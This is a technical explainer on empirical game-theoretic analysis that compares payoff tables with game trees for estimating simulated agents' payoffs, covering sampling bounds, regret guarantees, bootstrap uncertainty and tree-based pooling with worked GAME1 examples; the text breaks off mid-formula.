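# Estimating AI agents' payoffs from simulated play: game trees compared with payoff tables

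## Simulated play, payoff tables and game trees

Empirical game-theoretic analysis (EGTA) applies game theory to situations that are too complicated to write down as equations but that a computer can simulate. An analyst runs software agents against each other many times, records what each agent earns, builds a small model of the game from those records, and computes how rational players would behave in the model. Researchers have used the method for more than twenty years on auctions, financial markets, poker and network security, and lately on agents built from large language models. The model is usually a table of average payoffs. A smaller group of researchers has used game trees, which also keep part of the order of play, and has tested whether they give better estimates.

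### Why analysts simulate

Game theory starts from a description of the game that specifies what each player can do, what they know when they act, and what each outcome is worth to them. The rules of chess or poker provide this description. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) point out in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* that in other settings, formal descriptions have proved feasible only for highly stylized versions of the real situation, and someone then has to judge whether the omitted details matter.

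The running example is a series of auctions in which an auctioneer sells several goods one after another by sealed bid. Each bidder knows what the goods are worth to itself but has only probabilities for what they are worth to its rivals, and it learns a little more after every sale. A complete strategy must specify a bid for every possible valuation and every possible history of results. Although the rules fit in a paragraph, the game has no analytic solution outside a few well-crafted special cases, but it is easy to simulate.

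Runs can take a lot of computing time, though. In one supply-chain trading game that Wellman and colleagues discuss, a single run took seven hours of processor time and the payoffs were very noisy, so it matters how much an analyst can learn from each run.

### The EGTA cycle

*Methods for Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, 2006) described the approach as a bridge between game theory and simulation. The approach repeats a cycle of steps, each of which the auction illustrates.

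The analyst first chooses a few strategies. In the example, each strategy is to bid a fixed fraction (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7) of the amount the next good would add to the value of what the bidder has already won. A strategy profile assigns one strategy to each player, so three bidders with three strategies make 27 profiles, but only ten are distinct if the bidders are interchangeable. Wellman and colleagues simulated each distinct profile 10,000 times and averaged the payoffs. Those averages make up the empirical game, a model that covers only the strategies tried so far.

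The analyst then solves the model. If all three bidders use 0.3, each earns 51.5. If one bidder switches to 0.5 while the others stay at 0.3, that bidder earns 44.2, and switching to 0.7 instead earns 28.9. No bidder gains by switching alone, so all three using 0.3 is a Nash equilibrium of the empirical game.

The last step is to add strategies and repeat the process. A bidder who tries 0.4 against two rivals at 0.3 earns about 50.5, so the equilibrium holds against that deviation. The example contains no runs at 0.2, so the averages give no direct evidence on whether bidding lower would earn more.

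Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a procedure that Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, automates the search for new strategies. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure as a loop. Each player starts with a small set of strategies, and the analyst simulates every combination of them. The meta-strategy solver then picks a target profile from the resulting game, most often a Nash equilibrium. For each player in turn, a learning algorithm trains a best response, a strategy that earns as much as possible while the other players keep to their part of the target. The new strategies join the game, the analyst simulates the new combinations, and the loop repeats until the iterations run out or no player can gain much by deviating. The learning algorithm is usually deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial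 and error, but in *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), Hennes, Li and colleagues had a language model write the best responses as program code. Simulation takes much of the computation. For games between a network's attacker and its defender, *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) reports that solving the current game takes almost no computation and training takes a bounded amount, while estimating payoffs takes many runs for every pairing of an attacker's strategy with a defender's.

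### One game, written two ways

GAME1, a much smaller game from *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2022), shows what the choice of model involves. Player 1 picks one of ten actions. A chance event that neither player controls then comes out as A or B, and the probability of A depends on Player 1's action. Player 2 sees the outcome but not Player 1's action, then picks one of ten actions, and both players receive their payoffs. The analyst knows these rules but not the probabilities or payoffs, and can learn about those only from runs.

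A game tree, which game theorists also call the extensive form, records all this in order. Here is the part of the tree that follows Player 1's third action:

```
Player 1 picks action 3
 |
 |-- A, with probability p(3)
 |     Player 2 sees A and picks 1, 2, ... 10
 |     leaves: (3,A,1), (3,A,2), ... (3,A,10)
 |
 |-- B, with probability 1 - p(3)
       Player 2 sees B and picks 1, 2, ... 10
       leaves: (3,B,1), (3,B,2), ... (3,B,10)
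```

The root has nine more branches of the same shape. The tree ends at its leaves, where the players receive their payoffs, and GAME1 has 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 leaves. Player 2 can face any of twenty positions. The ten positions after A differ only in Player 1's hidden action, so they form an information set, a group of positions that the player to move cannot distinguish. The ten positions after B form another.

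A payoff table, or normal form, leaves out the order of play. It has a row for each strategy of Player 1, a column for each strategy of Player 2, and a payoff for each player in every cell. Player 1 has ten strategies, one per action. A strategy for Player 2 must specify an action at each of that player's information sets, so it is a pair such as "4 after A, 9 after B". With ten choices after each event, Player 2 has 10 × 10 = 100 strategies, and the table has 10 × 100 = 1,000 cells.

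The tree shows what belongs in each cell. Write u(3,A,4) for the payoff a player receives at the leaf where Player 1 picked 3, A occurred and Player 2 picked 4. A small corner of the table then looks like this:

| Player 1's action | Player 2: 4 after A, 8 after B | Player 2: 4 after A, 9 after B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | p(3) × u(3,A,4) + (1 − p(3)) × u(3,B,8) | p(3) × u(3,A,4) + (1 − p(3)) × u(3,B,9) |
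| 5 | p(5) × u(5,A,4) + (1 − p(5)) × u(5,B,8) | p(5) × u(5,A,4) + (1 − p(5)) × u(5,B,9) |

The two cells in the top row share their first term with eight others in that row, one for each remaining reply to B. An analyst with only the table sees one number per cell and has no record of this overlap. For each player, 200 leaf payoffs and ten probabilities determine all 1,000 entries.

Regret measures how far a profile is from equilibrium. A player's regret is the most it could gain by changing only its own strategy:

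regret of player j = (j's best possible payoff against the others' current strategies) − (j's current payoff)

In an invented example, Player 1 picks action 3, which leads to A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. Player 2 plays action 4 after A and action 9 after B, earning 4 at the leaf after A and 1 at the leaf after B. Its expected payoff from the profile is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.1. If action 4 is its best reply to A, but its best reply to B would earn 3, its best possible expected payoff is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 3 = 3.7, and its regret is 3.7 − 3.1 = 0.6.

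In a Nash equilibrium, every player's regret is zero. The strategies may be random. For instance, Player 2 might pick 4 or 7 with equal probability whenever it sees A. To get a single regret figure for a whole profile, Konicki and colleagues add up the players' regrets, while Wellman and colleagues take the largest, so regret figures from different papers are not always comparable.

### What the comparison is about

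*Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2026) still describes the payoff table, or normal form, as the common choice, even though the simulated agents nearly always act in sequence and respond to what they observe. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) fills such a table by simulating each pair of strategies repeatedly from different starting states. *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* (Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues) estimates an empirical game among language models that negotiate over how to divide items.

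An analyst can estimate a game tree from the same simulations used to fill a payoff table. Suppose the analyst simulates the profile in which Player 1 picks 3 and Player 2 plays "4 after A, 9 after B", and in one run the event is A. To fill the table, the analyst records the two payoffs under that profile, one cell among 1,000, and ignores that A occurred. To fill the tree, the analyst records the same payoffs under the leaf (3,A,4), which is used to estimate ten cells of the table, and counts one more A after action 3, which affects the estimates for all 100 cells in that row. The tree estimate of a profile's payoff combines the average payoffs at the leaves that profile can reach with the observed frequencies of chance events.

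Both models can be built from the same runs, so the comparison is between two ways of using the same data. For a fixed number of runs, the questions are which model gives payoffs closer to the true ones and which leads to an equilibrium that the players would have less reason to abandon.

To use a game tree, the analyst needs a simulator that reports the events of each run along with the final payoffs, and has to know where each event belongs in the order of play. Konicki and colleagues assume both. If the simulator returns only final payoffs, the analyst has to use a payoff table.

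### Three kinds of error

"Closer to the true payoffs" and "a better equilibrium" are different standards, and a model can fall short of them for different reasons.

Payoff sampling error comes from having too few runs, and more runs shrink it. Ten runs of a GAME1 profile may produce A eight times when its probability is 0.6, and the simulator may also add noise to the payoffs. With too few runs, the estimated game can have equilibria that the true game lacks. Wellman and colleagues generated 100 random auction games and looked for approximate equilibria after 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 runs per profile. At 100 runs they found many spurious equilibria, which steadily disappeared as they added runs.

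Lasting model error comes from treating different situations as one, and more runs do not remove it. An analyst might, for example, leave the chance event out of GAME1 and record each run only by the two players' actions. Player 1 picks 3, so A has probability 0.7 and B has probability 0.3, and action 4 gives Player 2 a payoff of 4 after A and 0 after B. If half of the runs come from the profile with "4 after A, 9 after B" and half from the one with "9 after A, 4 after B", the average recorded payoff for actions 3 and 4 will settle at 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.8. But under the first profile, Player 2 uses action 4 only after A, where it always earns 4. The full payoff table avoids this error for the profiles it lists, because each profile has its own cell and the average in that cell approaches the true payoff. A tree that keeps A and B separate also avoids it. The risk is in trees that leave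 things out, as trees for any large game must.

The simulator also differs from the real auction or negotiation it imitates. This difference affects payoff tables and game trees equally, so it is not a reason to choose one over the other.

The error that matters most to someone who wants to predict or advise players is the computed equilibrium's regret in the full game, which includes every strategy the simulator allows, even those nobody has tried yet. An equilibrium has zero regret in the empirical game by definition, but its regret in the full game can be large even when every payoff in the model is exact. Wellman and colleagues illustrate this with a two-player game that has four strategies and no sampling error. With only strategy 1 in the model, both players use it and earn 1, though either could earn 4 by switching to strategy 4, so the regret is 3. Adding strategy 2 moves the equilibrium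 to a profile with regret 4, and adding strategy 3 moves it to one with regret 5. The regret falls to zero only when strategy 4 is added.

Konicki and colleagues adapt an earlier proof to show that payoff error bounds regret. If every payoff in the empirical game is within ε of the truth, no player's true regret in an exact equilibrium of that game exceeds 2ε. This is because the model's estimate of a player's current payoff may be too high by up to ε, and its estimate of the payoff from switching may be too low by up to ε. If the solver finds only an approximate equilibrium, in which some player could still gain γ within the model, the limit becomes 2ε + γ. Smaller payoff errors therefore give a tighter guarantee, which is the main theoretical reason to care about the choice between table and tree. But the guarantee applies only after the cycle has ended with no player having a better response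 outside the model. In the four-strategy game, ε is zero from the start, but regret is guaranteed to be zero only after strategy 4 has joined.

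## Estimating a payoff table by averaging whole runs

To fill one cell of a payoff table, an analyst simulates the strategy profile m times and averages what each player earned. If a player earned x₁, x₂, ..., xₘ in those runs, then

table estimate = (x₁ + x₂ + ... + xₘ) / m

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole exercise would equal the true payoff. Konicki and colleagues prove this by grouping the runs by the leaf where they ended, though the analyst doesn't need to know the leaves to compute the estimate. Let r(t) be the probability that the profile leads to leaf t, and u(t) the player's expected payoff there. Of m runs, an average of m × r(t) end at t, and each of those earns u(t) on average, so the expected total is m times the sum of r(t) × u(t) over all leaves. Dividing by m gives the sum itself, which is by definition the profile's payoff.

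### Two sources of variance

An unbiased estimate from a few runs can still be far off. How far depends on the variance of a single run, which has two parts. Payoffs differ among runs that end at the same leaf, because the simulator adds noise there. They also differ because chance sends runs to different leaves, which pay different amounts. Write v(t) for the noise variance at leaf t and U for the profile's true payoff. Then

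variance of one run = sum of r(t) × v(t) + sum of r(t) × (u(t) − U)²

and the variance of the table estimate is this total divided by m.

In the earlier GAME1 example, A has probability 0.7 and B has probability 0.3. Player 2 earns 4 after A and 1 after B, so the true payoff is 3.1. The difference between the leaf payoffs contributes a variance of 0.7 × 0.9² + 0.3 × 2.1² = 1.89. Konicki and colleagues gave the leaf payoffs in their tests a noise variance of 0.1. Adding that noise brings the total variance to 1.99, 95% of which comes from whether A or B occurs. With 500 runs, the estimate has a standard error (roughly, its typical distance from the truth) of √(1.99/500), or about 0.06.

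Chance also matters a great deal in larger simulations. In the sequential auctions that Wellman and colleagues use as their example, the main source of randomness is the draw of the bidders' valuations. In their supply-chain game, the noise came from swings in consumer demand. Players who randomize add to the same part of the variance, because their choices also send runs of one profile to different leaves. If A happens to come up in 80% of the GAME1 runs instead of 70%, the average rises by 0.3. A game tree can reduce this error by pooling counts of A across profiles.

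### How many runs a table needs

Suppose an analyst wants to compare 15 agents in a symmetric two-player game, where both players have the same options and payoffs. There are 105 pairings of two different agents and 15 of an agent with its own copy, which makes 120. Payoffs have a standard deviation of 3, and the analyst wants each average to be within 0.1 of the truth with 95% confidence. With many runs, an average follows roughly a normal distribution, which has 95% of its values within 1.96 standard errors of the mean. The requirement is therefore

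1.96 × 3 / √m ≤ 0.1, so m ≥ (1.96 × 3 / 0.1)² ≈ 3,460

That is 3,460 runs per pairing, or about 415,000 in all. If each run took seven hours, as in the supply-chain game, they would take about 330 years of processor time.

The 95% applies to each payoff separately. The 120 pairings involve 225 payoffs, because two different agents usually earn different amounts, and on average about 11 of the 225 will miss the target. An equilibrium calculation compares many entries, so the analyst would prefer a guarantee that covers them all at once. The standard tool is the union bound, by which the probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. Allowing each payoff a risk of 0.05/225 therefore keeps the total risk to at most 5%. This works even when errors are correlated, as they may be for two payoffs from the same run.

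Hoeffding's inequality supplies the risk for each payoff without assuming a normal distribution. If payoffs always lie within a range of width c, then

probability that the average is off by ε or more ≤ 2 × exp(−2mε² / c²)

For one payoff and an accepted risk δ, setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for m gives m ≥ c² × ln(2/δ) / (2ε²). For K payoffs at once, each gets a risk of δ/K, and the requirement becomes

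m ≥ c² × ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²)

The range enters as a square, which makes the formula expensive. If the 15 agents' payoffs can lie anywhere between 0 and 20, Hoeffding's inequality has to allow for a variance as high as c²/4 = 100, although the actual variance is 9. Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and Greenwald (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games*, therefore used a version of Bennett's inequality, which takes the variance v into account and requires

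m ≥ 2 × ln(2K/δ) × (c/(3ε) + v/ε²)

The variance v is not known beforehand, so it has to be estimated from the same runs, with a safety margin added. The calculations below use the true variance of 9 and omit the margin.

| Method, for a precision of 0.1 at 95% confidence | Runs per pairing | Runs in all |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation, each payoff separately | 3,460 | 415,000 |
| Normal approximation, all 225 payoffs together | 12,300 | 1.5 million |
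| Bennett, all 225 together | 17,600 | 2.1 million |
| Hoeffding, each payoff separately | 73,800 | 8.9 million |
| Hoeffding, all 225 together | 182,000 | 22 million |

Bennett's inequality requires about 40% more runs than the normal approximation, but its guarantee holds for any finite number of runs. The normal approximation has no such guarantee, and Areyan Viqueira and colleagues warn that its errors grow when an analyst estimates many payoffs at once.

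Precision has the largest effect on the number of runs needed per pairing. Halving ε roughly quadruples it. Doubling the number of agents to 30 raises the Hoeffding requirement per pairing by only 15%, because K appears inside a logarithm, but the number of pairings to simulate rises to 465. Control variates and regression can lower all these figures while keeping the table.

### From payoff error to regret

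If every payoff in the table is within ε of the truth, the computed equilibrium has a regret of at most 2ε, as the previous section noted. For switches within the table, the proof takes three lines. A randomized profile's payoff is a weighted average of cells, so it is within ε of the truth too. Let σ be an equilibrium of the estimated game, and let one player switch to any other strategy s in the table while the others keep to σ. Then

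- true payoff from s ≤ estimated payoff from s + ε
- estimated payoff from s ≤ estimated payoff from σ, because σ is an equilibrium of the estimated game
- estimated payoff from σ ≤ true payoff from σ + ε

Together, these show that the true payoff from s is at most the true payoff from σ plus 2ε. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) contains an early statement of the result. For the 15 agents, estimating every payoff to within 0.1 guarantees a regret of at most 0.2.

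Conversely, every equilibrium of the true game has a regret of at most 2ε in the estimated game, by the same argument (Areyan Viqueira and colleagues show this result). An analyst who lists all profiles with an estimated regret of up to 2ε will therefore miss no true equilibria. The list will usually also contain profiles that are not equilibria, whose true regret can be as high as 4ε.

The limit of 2ε depends on the worst-estimated payoff in the table, which may belong to a strategy that nobody plays in equilibrium. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* proves a tighter limit for two players. For each of a player's strategies, it averages the payoff errors, weighted by the opponent's equilibrium probabilities, then doubles the largest average. Errors against strategies the opponent never plays therefore don't count. A further refinement counts only errors in the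 harmful direction, and it averaged a quarter of the standard limit across 240 test runs. Both of these limits require the true payoffs, so they explain why equilibria are often better than 2ε suggests but cannot certify a new one. To certify new equilibria, the paper offers a weaker certificate, which assumes the highest possible payoff wherever a player could switch to an unsimulated cell.

This also reduces how much of the table needs precise estimates. If the equilibrium among the 15 agents mixes only two of them, its regret depends on the 29 pairings that include at least one of the two. The analyst still needs rough estimates of the other 91 to find the equilibrium. The reduction can be small. In one of the paper's test games, a version of Colonel Blotto (where players divide soldiers among battlefields), each side's equilibrium used 12 of 21 strategies, so 82% of the cells needed precise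 estimates.

### Extending the bound to the full game

The bound covers switches to strategies outside the table only once the loop has finished. Konicki and colleagues prove this case by contradiction. Suppose the loop has finished, but some player could do better against the final equilibrium with a strategy outside the table than with any strategy in it. Then that player's best response is also outside the table, and the loop should have added it and continued. So no such strategy exists, and 2ε also limits regret in the full game.

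The argument also requires training to find exact best responses. If training can fall short of the best response by up to η, the loop may end too early, and the limit rises to 2ε + η. For a strategy trained by reinforcement learning, η is usually unknown. Konicki and colleagues used approximate best responses in GAME3, their largest test game, because each player has 3,652 information sets, which made exact ones infeasible. If the analyst stops the loop because the computing budget has run out, there may be no useful limit at all, as the earlier four-strategy example showed.

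### Stopping early where precision suffices

Giving every profile the same number of runs wastes many of them. The simplest remedy is to sample in rounds and stop sampling each payoff once its error bound meets the target, so payoffs with little variance finish first. Areyan Viqueira and colleagues also drop profiles that cannot be equilibria. If the current error bound is ε and a profile's estimated regret exceeds 2ε, its true regret must be above zero, so an analyst looking for equilibria without randomization can stop simulating it. For randomized equilibria, they remove only strategies that some alternative beats whatever the other players do.

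Tests of the cautious rule used randomly generated games. In zero-sum games with 30 strategies per player, reaching a precision of 0.125 took 28.4 million payoff samples with uniform sampling and 16.9 million with early stopping (both using Hoeffding's inequality). With five strategies per player, early stopping took more samples than uniform sampling, 940,000 compared with 540,000. Early stopping also did not reduce the number of samples in a game where many neighbouring profiles have the same payoff, because there was little to rule out.

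One of their guarantees was wrong. *Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (Mishra, Cousins and Greenwald, 2022) gives a counterexample in which the only real decision is between two options worth 2 and 1, and the target precision is 0.2. The algorithm stops sampling the worse option while its estimate is still 1.45, and later estimates the better one at 1.8. The worse option then has an estimated regret of 0.35, low enough to pass as an approximate equilibrium, but its true regret is 1 and the guaranteed maximum was 0.8. The guarantee did hold for exact equilibria of the estimated game, but solvers often return approximate ones. Mishra and colleagues fixed the error by making the rule for when to stop sampling stricter, and added a version that covers randomized equilibria. In some tests, their algorithms needed up to 50% fewer simulator queries than an algorithm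 that stops sampling payoffs only when they are well estimated.

These methods save runs only for analysts who can already do many. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* tried one of the corrected algorithms on two games with 21 strategies per side. With twenty times the budget of one basic pass over the table, the algorithm dropped no payoffs. With a hundred times that budget, it dropped 0.5% of the payoffs in one game and 6.1% in the other.

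When the simulation budget is small, analysts use search rules that look for one good profile. Minimum-regret-first search, which Wellman and colleagues describe, records the largest gain from switching found so far for each simulated profile. It then picks the profile where that gain is smallest and simulates an untried switch from that profile. It typically confirms a low-regret profile after simulating a small fraction of the table, but it treats every simulated payoff as exact.

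The cybersecurity paper's own method scores each cell by multiplying how much the equilibrium seems to use it by how uncertain its payoff is, and usually simulates the highest-scoring cell next. It occasionally picks a cell at random instead, because the uncertainty estimates can be wrong. Compared with an otherwise identical version that chose every cell at random, the scoring rule cut average regret from 0.058 to 0.024 in one game and from 0.162 to 0.082 in Colonel Blotto, on a payoff scale from 0 to 1.

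Sampling that responds to earlier results complicates the statistics. Ordinary confidence intervals assume that the number of runs was fixed in advance. If an analyst keeps checking the results and stops at a convenient moment, these intervals will miss the true payoff more often than their stated error rate. The remedy is to use slightly wider intervals that remain valid no matter when sampling stops.

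### Reporting uncertainty with the bootstrap

Worst-case bounds can be too loose to use. Wellman and colleagues simulated a small auction with two bidders and two strategies, using 20 runs per strategy profile. Bennett's inequality bounded the error in the estimated payoffs at about 5.63, which limits the computed equilibrium's regret to about 11.3, but its true regret was 0.01.

*Bootstrap Statistics for Empirical Games* (Wiedenbeck, Cassell and Wellman) proposes estimating the uncertainty from the recorded payoffs. For a profile with 20 recorded runs, the analyst draws 20 at random with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all, and averages their payoffs. Doing this for every profile produces a slightly different table. The analyst calculates the regret of the original equilibrium in the new table, repeats the procedure many times, and reports the 95th percentile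 of these regrets as an upper limit. In the small auction, that limit was 0.72, which is far more informative than 11.3.

The method is not proven to work here, so Wiedenbeck and colleagues tested it on games whose true payoffs they knew. In the settings they report, the true regret was below the 95% limit between 92% and just over 99% of the time. The limits also show how misleading a small sample can be. In noisy four-player games with payoffs from 0 to 100, the limit for equilibria without randomization fell from 34.4 after 10 runs per profile to 1.5 after 100 runs.

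Wiedenbeck and colleagues also used the bootstrap to decide when to stop, sampling until the 95% limit on regret fell below 0.5. In the noisiest random games, this rule took an average of 94 runs per profile and left an average regret of 0.93. Waiting until the equilibria stopped changing took 79 runs and left an average regret of 2.64. Waiting for small standard errors took the maximum of 1,000 runs and left an average regret of 0.52. The bootstrap rule therefore needed far fewer runs than the standard-error rule, but its average regret was still above the 0.5 target, and they advise collecting extra runs when payoffs are very noisy. Like the 2ε bound, the bootstrap covers only switches to strategies in the table.

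### Small errors, different equilibria

Low regret does not mean that the analyst has found the right equilibrium, or even one that resembles it. Consider an invented symmetric game with two strategies, X and Y:

| A player's own strategy, then its opponent's | True payoff | Estimated payoff |
|---|---|---|
| X against X | 5.00 | 4.96 |
| Y against X | 4.95 | 5.04 |
| X against Y | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Y against Y | 2.00 | 2.00 |

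In the true game, it is an equilibrium for both players to use X and earn 5 each, and another for both to use Y and earn 2 each. In the estimated game, Y beats X whatever the opponent does, so the only equilibrium is for both to use Y. The predicted earnings therefore fall from 5 to 2 each, even though no payoff is off by more than 0.09, which is within the precision that the 15-agent example needed over a million runs to reach. The 2ε bound still holds, because both using Y is an equilibrium of the true game and so has zero regret.

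An analyst who reports every profile with an estimated regret of up to 2ε would catch this case, because the profile where both players use X has an estimated regret of 0.08, below the 0.2 cutoff. The problem is harder to notice in PSRO, because the solver usually returns one equilibrium and PSRO trains the next strategies against it. An error of less than a tenth of a point can therefore also change which strategies enter the table.

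## Estimating a game tree from the same runs

Konicki and colleagues gave the name tree-exploiting EGTA, or TE-EGTA, to their method of building the empirical game as a game tree.

### From recorded runs to a payoff

The analyst starts with the outline of the tree, which has the right moves and chance events in the right order but no numbers. Four steps turn the runs into payoff estimates:

1. For each run, follow the reported moves and events from the root and note the leaf where the run ended.
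2. At each leaf, average each player's payoffs over all the runs that ended there, whichever profile they came from.
3. At each chance event, divide the number of runs with a given outcome by the number of runs that reached the event, again counting runs of every profile.
4. For the profile of interest, multiply each leaf's average payoff by the probability of reaching that leaf, and add up the results.

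The probability in step 4 combines two kinds of factor. The chance probabilities are the estimates from step 3. The players' move probabilities need no estimating, because the strategies themselves specify them. Suppose that in GAME1 Player 1 always picks action 3, A has followed in 70% of the runs with that action, and Player 2 picks 4 or 7 with equal probability after A. The leaf (3,A,4) then gets a weight of 1 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. Writing û(t) for the average payoff at leaf t,

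tree estimate = sum over leaves of û(t) × (move probabilities on the path to t) × (estimated chance probabilities on the path to t)

When neither player randomizes, every move probability is 0 or 1, so a GAME1 profile can reach only two leaves, one after A and one after B.

Konicki and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased, like the table estimate. In practice, the runs may never reach some leaves. Suppose A has a probability of 0.001 and 2,500 runs use a particular reply to it. There is about an 8% chance that none of them reaches the leaf for A and that reply. Runs with other replies may still have shown that A occurs, in which case the analyst has a probability for A but no payoff to multiply it by. Konicki and colleagues include only the parts of the tree that some run has reached, so rare events can be missing until the analyst simulates more.

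### Ten runs, counted two ways

Konicki and colleagues illustrate the method with ten runs of one GAME1 profile, in which Player 1 picks action 1 and Player 2 plays "1 after A, 1 after B". Player 1's payoffs are 99, 95, 100, 96, 95, 100, 92, 95, 93 and 94. The table estimate is their average, 95.9.

For the tree, the analyst also needs to know that A occurred in the first six runs and B in the other four. The six payoffs at the leaf after A average 97.5, and the four at the leaf after B average 93.5. There are also ten runs of a second profile, in which Player 1 picks the same action but Player 2 replies differently to both events. Those runs end at other leaves, so their payoffs are no help here. But the chance event comes before Player 2 moves and has the same probabilities under both profiles. A occurred in five of the second ten runs, which makes 11 out of 20 overall, and the tree estimate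 is

0.55 × 97.5 + 0.45 × 93.5 = 95.7

A was slightly overrepresented in the first ten runs and is the better event for Player 1, so the tree estimate is lower. The example gives no true payoff, so there is no way to tell whether 95.7 is closer to the truth. If the real probability of A were 0.6, the correction would have made the estimate worse. Based on the spread of the ten payoffs, the standard error falls from about 0.91 to 0.81, so a shift of 0.2 is small compared with the remaining uncertainty.

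Profiles can share leaves as well as chance events. Suppose the second profile had used the same reply to A but a different reply to B, and its five runs with A had an average payoff of 96.4. Pooling those five payoffs with the other six would make the leaf's average 97.0 and the tree estimate 0.55 × 97.0 + 0.45 × 93.5 = 95.4.

With only the first profile's runs, the analyst would have put the probability of A at 6/10 and calculated

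0.6 × 97.5 + 0.4 × 93.5 = 95.9

which is the table estimate again. This is no accident. Each leaf average is a total divided by the number of runs at that leaf, and the estimated probability of reaching the leaf is the same number of runs divided by m. The two counts cancel, which leaves the sum of all payoffs divided by m. Adding more chance events changes nothing. If A occurs in 12 of 20 runs, and a later event C occurs in 3 of those 12, the tree gives the path a probability of 12/20 × 3/12 = 3/20, the share of runs that took it. Splitting the runs of a single profile by event therefore gains nothing, and the whole improvement comes from pooling. In the experiments of Konicki and colleagues, the two methods accordingly start with identical errors, because each begins with one randomly chosen profile.

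Profiles whose strategies randomize are an exception. If Player 2 picks 4 or 7 with equal probability but happens to pick 4 in 60% of the runs, the table average keeps that imbalance, whereas the tree uses the known probability of 0.5. Using the known probability helps even with a single profile. However, analysts usually simulate profiles without randomization and calculate the payoffs of mixtures from those, which limits the benefit.

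Pooling also lets us use the tree to estimate payoffs for profiles that nobody has simulated. The two profiles in the example have produced runs at four leaves, and the estimate for "1 after A, 2 after B" uses only two of them. If the second profile's runs with B had an average payoff of 90, the estimate for this unsimulated combination would be 0.55 × 97.5 + 0.45 × 90 = 94.1. Its cell in the payoff table would still be empty. Ten profiles are enough to reach every leaf that follows one of Player 1's actions ("1 after A, 1 after B", "2 after A, 2 after B" and so on). So 100 profiles can cover all of GAME1, whose payoff table has 1,000 cells.

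### How far pooling reduces the error

GAME1 is simple enough that the gain can be calculated directly. The derivation below is not from Konicki and colleagues' paper. Player 2 has K possible replies after each event (K = 10 in the original game), and so has K² strategies against each of Player 1's actions. The analyst simulates each resulting profile m times. Event A has probability p, payoffs at every leaf have noise variance s², and the average payoffs at the two leaves a profile can reach differ by d.

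For the table, the variance formula from the previous section becomes

variance of the table estimate = [s² + p(1 − p)d²] / m

For the tree, the contributions of noise and chance shrink by different amounts. Any given reply to A appears in K of the K² profiles, and a share p of those profiles' runs end at the corresponding leaf. The leaf's average payoff is therefore based on about mKp runs and has a variance of s²/(mKp). The estimate weights this average by p, so the leaf contributes p² × s²/(mKp) = p × s²/(mK) to the variance. The leaf after B similarly contributes (1 − p) × s²/(mK), and the two contributions add up to s²/(mK).

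All mK² runs pass the chance event, so the estimated probability of A has a variance of p(1 − p)/(mK²). An error in that probability shifts the payoff by d times as much. Adding the two parts gives

variance of the tree estimate ≈ s²/(mK) + p(1 − p)d²/(mK²)

The formula is approximate because the number of runs at each leaf is random, but this hardly matters with hundreds of runs. When K = 1, it reduces to the table formula because there is only one profile and nothing to pool.

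With s² = 0.1 (the noise level in Konicki and colleagues' tests), p = 0.5, d = 2, m = 500 and K = 5, the standard errors are:

| Source of error | Payoff table | Game tree | Table error divided by tree error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise at the leaves | 0.014 | 0.006 | 2.2 |
| Which event occurs | 0.045 | 0.009 | 5 |
| Both together | 0.047 | 0.011 | 4.3 |

The table would need about 9,200 runs per profile, instead of 500, to match the tree's standard error. With K = 10, the tree's standard error would be 0.006, less than a seventh of the table's.

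How much a tree helps depends on where the variance comes from. If chance accounts for nearly all of it, the standard error falls by a factor of K. If the two leaves have the same average payoff, chance adds no variance and the factor is √K. A tree should therefore help most in games where early chance events strongly affect payoffs, provided that many profiles share those events.

Pooling can make the estimate slightly worse when, as in the ten-run example, other profiles add counts of A and B but no payoffs at the relevant leaves. The plain average weights every payoff equally, which is the best way to average out noise. The tree weights payoffs unequally to correct for chance. To a close approximation, this correction helps when p(1 − p)d² is greater than s²/m. With the numbers above and p = 0.5, that holds whenever the leaves differ by more than about 0.03, so the tree can do worse only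 when the event barely affects payoffs.

The comparison so far gave every profile 500 runs, so a larger K also meant more runs in total. Fixing the total is more realistic. Suppose the analyst has 12,500 runs for each of Player 1's actions. With K = 5, each profile still gets 500 runs. With K = 10, each gets only 125, and the table's standard error doubles from 0.047 to 0.094. The tree's standard error rises only from 0.011 to 0.013, because all 12,500 runs still pass through the chance event and only the leaves get fewer visits each.

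The tree therefore also becomes harder to estimate accurately as the game grows. Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2025), in *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO*, found that trees that grew at a moderate rate did better than those that grew faster. They attribute this to less accurate estimates for each path when a fixed budget is spread over a larger tree.

The gain can be even larger for regret, which depends on differences between payoffs. Suppose Player 2 considers changing only its reply to A, and the new reply lowers its payoff at that leaf by 0.5. The true loss is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The table estimates this loss by subtracting one cell from another, and each cell has its own payoff noise and its own random frequencies of A and B. With K = 5 and the other numbers as before, the difference has a standard error of about 0.059. In the tree, both estimates use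 the same leaf after B and the same probability of A, so most of their shared error cancels and the standard error falls to about 0.007, nearly nine times smaller. The errors don't cancel this way when comparing two of Player 1's actions, because those actions lead to different chance events and different leaves.

### The published guarantee

Konicki and colleagues' main theoretical result compares error bounds. It assumes that the payoffs the simulator returns have an upper and a lower limit. For any accepted risk δ and the same number m of runs per profile, there are two positive constants, one for the table and one for the tree, such that

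tree bound / table bound = 1/√c

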